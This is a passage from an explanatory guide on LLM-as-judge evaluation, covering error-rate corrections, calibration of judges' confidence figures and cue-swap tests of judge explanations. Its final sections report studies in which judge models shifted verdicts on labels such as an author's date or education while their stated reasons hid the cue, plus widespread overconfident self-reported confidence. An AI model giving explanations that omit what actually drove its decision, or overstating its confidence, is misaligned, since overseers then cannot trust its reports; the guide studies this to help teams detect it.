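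In the support example, with a new batch of 1,000 replies, their formula gives an interval from roughly 0% to 72%, so reporting the corrected rate of 40% without the interval would be badly misleading. About 90% of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 20 bad replies. With 100 bad replies in the sample and the same error rates, the interval would shrink to 21% to 60%. The team shouldn't look for these extra replies among those the judge failed, because that would make the specificity look too high.

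Having people label 100 randomly chosen replies from the new batch would give a tighter interval, about 30% to 50% if they passed 40. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge is better than this, given the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. Just above that level, the judge is better only when the true pass rate is near 50%, but at 0.90 it is better for any true rate between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is more attractive when one labelled sample can be used for many batches, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

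### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction allows the share of good replies to change in the new batch, but it assumes that the judge is as likely to recognise a good reply (its sensitivity) or a bad one (its specificity) as it was in the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It uses GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments are similar and corrects the result with error rates from 164 labelled pairs. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so moderate changes in these rates would affect the corrected result less than in the support example.

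The assumption could fail if, for example, the company moves from human support agents to a chatbot whose mistakes are more fluent. Suppose the judge now misses 60% of bad replies instead of 50%, while the true pass rate is still 40%. The raw rate would be 71%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 56%. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, found some evidence of this kind of change. GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace a human grader on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by language models. The study had too few human graders to be conclusive.

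*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison between two models. The formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a small J magnifies every error. In the support example, J is 0.375, so each point of error in the raw rate becomes 2.7 points in the corrected rate.

Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but it was 12.7 points lower according to the raw verdicts. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In maths, the two models were almost equally accurate and J didn't differ significantly between them,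 but Gemma was still 9 points behind after the shared correction.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate on labelled answers from the same model. It then adjusts that rate by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the new answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares the 1978 formula with this kind of estimator, which generally needs fewer labels for the same precision.

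Lee and colleagues favour the older formula because the simplest version of the alternative gives a wrong estimate when the pass rate changes between the labelled sample and the new batch. In the support example, the judge and the people both passed 80% of the labelled replies, so this version would leave the new batch's rate at 65%. The older formula still works when the pass rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, while PPI++ works when the error rates change if the team labels replies from the new batch. Labelling even a few dozen replies after each major change to the chatbot helps in both cases, because the team can check whether the old error rates still hold and, if they do, combine the old and new samples.

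A reported failure rate can't be usefully corrected when the judge finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents in live use that could detect only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported no failures in one batch. If a judge raises no false alarms, the corrected failure rate is the reported rate divided by the share of failures it catches, so a reported rate of zero stays zero however small that share is. Only human labels can show how many failures there were.

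### Where judges match people

On some tasks, judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with people on 1,994 items. The average kappa between two people was 0.801, and 27 judges reached the study's top tier. GPT-4.5 had a kappa of 0.806, and gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, had 0.765.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has five experts check its judges' scores for scientific work. For validity, kappa was 0.82 between the judge and the experts, and 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. For a five-level score of structure, the judge matched the experts' score exactly only two-thirds of the time, but it was within one level on 98.5% of 135 examples. In the 13 healthcare studies from the review mentioned earlier, the median agreement with experts was 0.83.

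Average agreement across criteria can be high even when agreement on some of them is low. In the psychosis study, the jury's kappa with people was 0.97 for whether a response failed to refer the user to help, but 0.34 for whether it embellished. A team that scores several criteria needs to check agreement on each one, because it may be able to automate some and leave the others to people.

It is also easier for a judge to match the rate at which people agree with each other when people disagree a lot. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, while two experts agreed with each other on only 58%. The comparisons covered just 10 pairs of reports. Two experts choosing at random between two options would agree about 50% of the time, so 58% suggests that the experts had no clear shared standard for the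 judge to meet.

Even high agreement with a majority can hide reasonable disagreement among human graders. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers. Where the rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split between two reasonable readings, but the models overwhelmingly followed the majority one. Similarly, if a company's returns policy has two defensible readings, its judge could score well against the majority label while consistently marking down replies that follow the other reading. The team should therefore settle what the policy means before using a judge to apply it.

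## Asking for a confidence figure and calibrating it

A confidence field is meant to help a team choose which of a thousand scores to check by hand. The error rates from a labelled sample can't do this, because they describe a judge's scores as a group. The headphones judge wrote 0.95 beside a wrong score. One such record proves little, but if most of the judge's wrong scores carry a 0.95, the field can't help the team choose.

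A confidence figure also has to be the probability of something definite. For a score from 1 to 5, "right" could mean the exact score that people would give, or a score within one level of it. The schema can settle this:

```json
"confidence": {
  "type": "integer",
  "description": "The probability, from 0 to 100, that two people using the same anchors would settle on exactly this score. 50 means the score is as likely to be wrong as right."
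}
```

The field belongs after the score, because a judge that writes its confidence first is rating a score it hasn't chosen yet.

### Three ways to get a figure

The stated confidence is the figure the model writes in the record. A team can also use the token probability of the score or the agreement among repeated runs, which is the share of runs that produce the same score.

Confidence figures from different methods can differ widely. Suppose the headphones judge explains first, puts a probability of 0.99 on "5" and then states a confidence of 0.95. Over ten runs it gives a 5 only seven times, because three of the explanations mention the wrong return period. Its confidence in the 5 is 0.99 by token probability, 0.95 by its own statement and 0.70 by agreement across runs.

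| Method | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One call to any model | The figure is often high whether or not the score is right |
| Token probability | Access to token probabilities | It approaches 1 once the judge has written its reasons |
| Agreement | Several calls per reply | A judge can repeat the same mistake every time |

### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

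Take ten answers that all carry a confidence of 0.9, of which seven are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

```
(7 × (0.9 - 1)² + 3 × (0.9 - 0)²) / 10  =  (0.07 + 2.43) / 10  =  0.25
```

When every answer carries the same confidence c, and a share a of them are right, the Brier score splits into two parts:

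```
Brier score = (c - a)² + a × (1 - a)
0.25        = 0.04     + 0.21
```

Changing the stated confidence to 0.7 for all ten answers removes the first part and leaves 0.21, the lowest score any single figure can give. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right.

The restated figures are calibrated, but all ten are 0.7, so they can't help anyone find the three wrong answers. They lack discrimination, the property of being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for these ten answers, whether the figures are all 0.9 or all 0.7.

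Now suppose the judge gives 1.0 to five of the right answers and 0.4 to the remaining five answers, two of which are right. Each figure matches the accuracy of its group, and the Brier score falls to 0.12. Of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 15 are in the right order and 6 are tied. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86.

When the figures vary, the usual way to measure the gap is to sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across the groups, ignoring its direction:

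```
ECE = sum over groups of  (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy - mean confidence|
```

ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel out underconfidence in another. Suppose a model gets three of five answers right at 0.9 confidence and four of five right at 0.5. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.7, but its ECE is 0.3. ECE also depends on where the groups begin and end, which is one reason *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by Brier score instead.

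Even good results on all these measures can mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. A confidence score that depended only on the question's difficulty, and ignored the answer, had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. The paper also tested ten real methods on 11 models and found that, for most methods, confidence changed too little when the meaning of an answer changed.

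A team can check its judge for this by replacing the score in some records and asking for the confidence again. If the judge gives a confidence of 90 for a score of 5 and also for a score of 2 on the same reply, its confidence is little evidence that the score is right.

### How well models do

In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues) and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans) showed that models could express calibrated confidence with suitable prompting, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' review of earlier work. In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues) reported that models trained on human feedback could state confidence figures that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. According to Cacioli's summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026),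 the models were still overconfident with simple prompts. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues) also found frequent overconfidence in 2023, though more capable models tended to do better.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues' benchmark, ConfidenceBench, asks for an answer and a probability in JSON. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions covering spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times. The baseline is a guesser that picks one of the four options at random and states 25%, for a Brier score of 0.1875.

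The last column below gives the Brier score each would have had by always stating its own overall accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

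Five models did worse than the baseline, but the Brier score can favour the less accurate of two calibrated models. A guesser that is right a quarter of the time and states 25% gets 0.1875, which is better than the 0.25 of a model that is right half the time and states 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the baseline, but its confidence figures were more informative than a constant would have been. By contrast, replacing every one of Flash-Lite's figures with 55% would have cut its Brier score by a third. The two leading models tied, but Opus 4.6 improved more on the score a constant would have given it, so its confidence figures better separated right answers from wrong ones.

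Longer tasks gave a similar spread. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six models answer 41 financial questions by searching a folder of documents. Each model tried every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. These are the answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave with a confidence of 90 or more:

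| Model | Folder | Answers | Mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full folder | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full folder | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

Fable 5 was close to calibrated in this range but overconfident just below it. For the 46 answers it rated from 80 to 89, its average confidence was about 86, but it was right 65% of the time.

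These accuracy figures come from an automatic grader that rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the reference had "$8.4 million". Such errors make a model look more overconfident than it is. With the full folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, but that share fell to about 50% in a provisional rescoring done largely by AI. Sánchez warns against quoting either percentage without naming the scoring method. High-confidence mistakes remained common under every method tried, so the overconfidence is real, though its size is uncertain. Label errors also matter when testing a model used as a judge, because every wrong human label makes the judge's confidence look worse.

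### Where the number comes from

Three studies from 2026 examined the internal activity of open models to find out how they produce a confidence figure. This activity is a long list of values at each token, which researchers can read, copy or change.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Gemma 3 27B a question, the model's own answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Since a model works only from the text so far, its activity at the line break can't reflect the request that follows. Yet changing that activity raised or lowered the rating. Copying it from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, but making the same change one token later did not. Gemma apparently evaluates its answer as the answer ends, then retrieves the result when prompted for a rating.

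That evaluation contains more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. But token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma, and found a broadly similar pattern in two models from other companies.

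*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar fitted a weighted sum of a model's internal values to predict how often it would solve a problem in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rates. A second weighted sum predicted the model's stated confidence, but the two sets of weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). The model's internal values therefore held usable information about its accuracy that its stated confidence largely did not reflect.

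The two studies set different tasks, which may explain much of the gap between their results. Kumaran's team asked the model about an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar asked for its chance of solving a problem without first solving it. A confidence field that comes after the score is closer to the task Kumaran's team set.

Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning about a problem distorts the stated confidence, but this isn't evidence against letting a judge explain before it states its confidence. Their combined prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they measured the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect must therefore come from the instructions.

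Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied confident mistakes in two models with 3 billion parameters each. When they replaced a model's wrong answer with the correct one and asked for its confidence again, the figure sometimes dropped sharply. They traced the inflated figures to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of these cut ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama-3.2-3B. The Brier scores improved too. But both measures also improve when every figure drops towards the model's accuracy, as in the ten-answer example, so these results don't establish that the adjusted figures were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

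### Why training doesn't easily fix it

All these interventions need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API don't have. A model's developer could train it to state better confidence figures, but its tendency to state high ones makes this harder. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the distribution of figures before such training the confidence prior. In three small open models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

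Reinforcement learning has a model generate responses, gives each a reward and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. One method uses this reward, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence:

```
reward = z - (c - z)²
```

A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1. The reward favours low confidence in mistakes, but the model learns only from the figures it writes. If it almost never writes 0.1, it has little chance to learn when 0.1 would be better. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Training had mostly moved the model from some high figures to others, much like restating 0.9 as 0.7.

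Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, on examples that cover the whole confidence range evenly. Each example's target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the score for that response, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They report better calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, at similar accuracy.

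Cacioli had a related problem with Gemma 3 4B, which gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.554. The preregistered plan was to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and train the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. To avoid training on wrong answers, the plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model had hardly any examples of low confidence. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, these results required stopping the project.

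Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets. But the model now wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77.1% of the time when it wrote 95%. Its accuracy was still only 49.7%. This second attempt was exploratory and used one model and one training run, so it needs repeating.

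Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample method, which counts how many of the samples are right and so requires the answer key. On live data, a team could instead measure how often the samples agree, but a mistake that the model made in all ten would then get full confidence.

### Mapping stated confidence to observed accuracy

A team can't retrain a commercial judge, but it can replace the judge's confidence figures with more accurate ones. For Cacioli's second model, software could change 95% to 77% and 5% to 22%.

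For the support judge, the team groups a random sample of labelled replies by stated confidence. Here is an invented sample of 400:

| Stated confidence | Replies | Scores that match people's | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 168 | 84% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| 0.85 | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| 0.70 or less | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The software keeps the original figure and stores the observed accuracy in a separate field, so a reply with a stated confidence of 0.95 also gets a calibrated figure of 0.84. The team then tests the mapping on labelled replies that it didn't use to build the table. Estimates from small groups are rougher, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for the group of 40, compared with about 5 for the group of 200.

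Observed accuracy doesn't always rise with stated confidence. When Fable 5 had only the relevant documents, it was right on 1 of 1 answers rated below 60, 4 of 5 rated 60 to 79, 13 of 20 rated 80 to 89, and 92 of 97 rated 90 or more. Isotonic regression merges neighbouring groups until accuracy no longer falls as confidence rises. Here it would merge the first three groups, giving an accuracy of 69% (18 of 26) for answers rated below 90 and 95% for the rest. Miao and Ungar used this method on held-out data to calibrate their predictions of accuracy.

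With few labels, a smooth curve is often safer. Platt scaling fits one with only two adjustable numbers, a and b, where s is the original figure:

```
calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a × s + b)))
```

Neither method can make the figures better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because neither reverses the order of any two figures. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it rated every answer at 90 or more. A mapping could lower those figures to about 83%, but it couldn't pick out the wrong answers unless they already tended to have slightly lower figures.

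If there are enough labels, the team should also check the mapping separately for high and low scores. A score of 5 with a stated confidence of 0.95 may be wrong more often than a score of 2 with the same confidence, and a single mapping would hide this difference.

### Setting a threshold for human review

The threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a review costs $2, always finds the right score, and prevents a loss of $10 if the judge's score was wrong. A review is worth paying for when the chance of a wrong score is above 2/10, so the team should review any score with a calibrated confidence below 0.80. In the sample, that means every score stated below 0.95:

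| Scores that people review | Reviews | Wrong scores left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 111 | $1,110 |
| Stated below 0.85 | 40 | 87 | $950 |
| Stated below 0.90 | 100 | 60 | $800 |
| Stated below 0.95 | 200 | 32 | $720 |
| All | 400 | 0 | $800 |

Without the mapping, the team would have applied the 0.80 threshold to the stated figures, reviewed only 40 replies and paid $950. If a wrong 5 costs more than a wrong 2, the 5s need a higher threshold.

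A team that can do only a fixed number of reviews can choose them without the mapping, by starting with the lowest stated figures and working up. How well this works depends on the judge's discrimination.

Even the cheapest option leaves 32 wrong scores, all with a stated confidence of 0.95. Reviewing only low-confidence scores would miss them, so the team should also send a small random share of the high-confidence scores for review. The reviewers' labels can show whether the mapping still holds.

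### When to refit the mapping

A mapping applies to one judge, one prompt and one kind of material. The team should refit it after any change to the judge model, the anchors, the scale, the order of the fields or the thinking setting. Like the judge's error rates, it can also become inaccurate when the replies change, because the new ones may be harder to judge without lowering the judge's confidence. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of maths problems after training it with the confidence reward. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A mapping fitted on the easier problems would have left it badly overconfident on the harder ones.

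Some changes go unannounced, so the team also needs a routine check. Each month it could label 100 random replies from the 0.95 group, where it expects about 84 of the judge's scores to match people's. Allowing for chance in both samples, fewer than about 75 matches would be a good reason to label a new batch and refit. If the group's true accuracy has fallen below 80%, the cost rule sends these scores to review as well, and the judge no longer saves the team any reviews.

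## Testing whether an explanation names what changed the score

People can check a score against the policy page and check whether an explanation describes the reply accurately, but neither check shows what caused the score. In the headphones example, the team found the cause only by deleting the agent's signature, which the explanation hadn't mentioned.

Researchers run the same kind of experiment on many texts. They add a cue, a detail unrelated to quality, and count how often it changes the verdict and how often the explanation mentions it.

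### The cue-swap test

The usual version has a judge compare two texts:

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same question, and keep their wording and order fixed.
2. Label each answer, for example "written by an expert" for the first and "from an unknown source" for the second.
3. Ask the judge which answer is better and why.
4. Swap the labels and ask again in a new call.
5. Count the pairs for which the choice changed.
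6. Search all the explanations for any mention of the labels.

The answers stay in the same order, so position bias can't explain a change. Two rates summarise the results:

```
verdict shift rate        = pairs whose verdict changes / all pairs
cue acknowledgement rate  = explanations that mention the cue / all explanations
```

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs twice, changes its verdict on 30 of them, and mentions the label in 2 of its 200 explanations. The verdict shift rate is 30%, and the cue acknowledgement rate is 1%.

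Some of those 30 verdicts might have changed anyway. To estimate how many, the team repeats the judgements without swapping the labels. If 8 verdicts change, only about 22 of the 30 percentage points can be attributed to the label. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points.

The direction of the changes provides another check. Suppose 26 of the 30 changes favour whichever answer has the "expert" label and 4 go the other way. Random changes should split about evenly, so the net effect of the label is 26 − 4 = 22 points. McNemar's test uses the same two counts:

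```
(26 - 4)² / (26 + 4) = 16.1
```

If the label had no effect, a value this large would turn up less than once in 10,000 tests.

The acknowledgement rate needs care too, because most of the 200 explanations come from pairs where the label changed nothing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts mentions only where the decision changed. Here that leaves 60 explanations, and if both mentions are among them, the rate is 3.3%. The paper also counts a detail as mentioned only if the explanation cites it as a reason or dismisses it as irrelevant, not if it just repeats the detail while describing the input. A keyword search can't make that distinction, so someone has to read the matches.

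The test covers decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Across 2,500 loan applications, a sentence about religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair of responses with different decisions, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A reader who saw only one response would have had no reason to doubt its explanation.

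### Six judges and six kinds of label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the cue-swap test on judges that return a JSON object. The prompt asked the judge to pick the better response and then give a brief reason, so a judge that followed this order made its choice before writing the reason.

The six judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. None is a current frontier model. Each judged 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The labels described the text's source (human, expert, language model or unknown), its date (1950 or 2025), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

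These are the results for date and education on the stories. A shift is the net movement, in percentage points, towards the story labelled as new or as the work of an educated author:

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: reasons that mention it | Education: shift | Education: reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
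| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Source labels had a similar effect. All six judges favoured stories labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model, by 7 to 45 points, and hardly ever mentioned the source. Claude 3 Haiku favoured stories attributed to older authors by 29 points, but no judge mentioned the author's age when choosing a story.

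The factual answers produced some clear exceptions. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and education in 58%, compared with 57% and 76% for Qwen. The date still shifted Gemma's choices by 37 points and Qwen's by 32. It shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, although none of GPT-4o's reasons mentioned it.

Gender labels shifted choices by only a few points, in no consistent direction, and no judge mentioned them. Ethnicity labels also had little effect, but on the factual answers Gemma mentioned them in 25% of its reasons, with a net shift of 0 points, and Qwen in 46%, with a net shift of −3 points. A judge can therefore cite a detail that had no measurable effect on its verdict.

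Some of these labels may be relevant. An explanation of a scientific topic from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert's answer may deserve more trust. A judge that uses such a label isn't necessarily making a mistake, but its explanation of the score is incomplete if it leaves the label out. Using the date is also harder to defend for stories, which don't become less accurate with age.

The prompt's wording may partly explain why judges didn't mention the labels more often. It asked why the chosen response was better, and the version for factual answers told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which don't cover labels. A judge might mention labels more often if asked for everything that affected its choice, but the study didn't test this.

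### The earlier two-judge study

Three of the same researchers had already run a smaller version of the test in *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025). They tested only source and date labels, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Neither judge mentioned a label in any explanation.

The paper reports how often each judge chose the first response. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown", and 44% with those labels swapped. Dates on the stories hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices (77% and 73%), but source labels shifted them by 22 points, from 83% when the first story was labelled human to 61% when it was labelled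 as a language model's.

GPT-4o's shifts are the same in both papers for almost every comparison. The 2026 paper therefore seems to extend the earlier one, and the two GPT-4o results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but they calculate it as the difference between the two selection rates. This difference is the net shift, like the 26 − 4 in the worked example, and it can be much smaller than the share that changed. With selection rates of 72% and 42%, anywhere from 30 to 86 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts could have changed.

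### Random variation at temperature zero

Neither paper repeats the judgements with the labels unchanged. Both set the temperature to 0 and assume this makes the judge deterministic, but commercial services often return different answers to identical requests even at that setting. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

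In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same inputs through Google's cloud platform. At temperature 0, flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and benchmark. One suspected cause is small rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing, though Ayyagari didn't test this. The 8 changes in the worked example are realistic for some judges but far too many for others, so a team has to measure its own judge's flip rate.

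The missing repeats matter less for a net shift than for a count of changes, because random changes tend to cancel out. If 8 of 100 verdicts changed at random, the net shift would usually be within 6 points of zero. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points and GPT-4o's of 30 are far outside that range. The gender results and several of the smaller source effects are within it. A shift just outside the range could also be due to chance if more verdicts changed. For example, GPT-4o favoured factual answers labelled human over unknown by 7 points. If 11 verdicts had moved towards the human label and 4 away from it, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

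The evidence for the large effects is therefore sound despite the missing control. The full ranking of sources (human, then language model, then unknown) is less certain because parts of it depend on shifts of only 2 to 5 points.

### When swapping the labels changes little

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to rank two summaries of the same document and explain the ranking. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

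The judges saw the summaries without labels, then with one labelled as a language model's work and the other as the output of an older summarising method. The researchers also swapped these labels. The counts below show how often each judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons:

| Judge | No labels | First labelling | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
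| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding labels changed the verdicts, but what the labels said seems to have mattered much less. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the jump from the first column to the second as strong anchoring on the label. However, a judge that preferred the "language model" label should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, and none of the judges did. The net shift between the two labellings was 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the others. A team that compared only labelled and unlabelled runs could not separate the effect of adding labels from the effect of what they said.

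Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated the distance between embeddings on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81 are hard to believe, because under the paper's formula they would mean that two explanations of the same comparison had largely opposite embeddings. The study also has no confidence intervals or repeated runs, as Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge, so it is weak evidence about explanations.

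Its proposed remedy, "proof before preference", is more useful. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, and then has to base its scores and ranking on those notes without editing them. With the first labelling, judges using this method declared a tie in 825 to 925 of the 1,000 comparisons and split the rest almost evenly. Asking a judge to reason through a list of criteria worked far less well, perhaps because the published template still puts the verdict before the explanation.

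Nearly all of these pairs really were ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would look just as resistant to labels. The method still needs a test on pairs where one text is clearly better. It also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, since a label could influence which passages the judge quotes. A program can at least check the quotations, as with the `evidence` field in the headphones record.

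### What an omission proves

If swapping a label changes the verdict and the explanation doesn't mention the label, the explanation is incomplete, but the omission isn't evidence of an intention to mislead. After choosing a story, a judge may just write the kind of reason that reviews usually contain, such as the story's vivid prose. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the gap undermines oversight whether or not the omission is deliberate. Similar doubts apply to the reasoning that models write before answering, which researchers test by planting hints instead of labels.

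The omission also does not prove that the stated reasons had no effect. In the worked example, 70 of the 100 verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and the quality of the texts may have decided many of them. Even where the label changed the verdict, clarity or accuracy could have contributed.

To find out whether a stated reason mattered, the team also has to change the detail it refers to. The headphones explanation cites the return period, so the team could change "60 days" in the reply to "90 days" and leave everything else alone. If the score stays at 5 over repeated runs, there is no sign that the judge was checking the number. If the score falls, both the signature and the return period affected it, and the explanation named only one of them.

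| | Changing the detail changes the score | Changing the detail doesn't change the score |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation names it | The experiment supports the explanation | The explanation names something with no detectable effect |
| The explanation omits it | The explanation is incomplete | There is no sign that the detail mattered |

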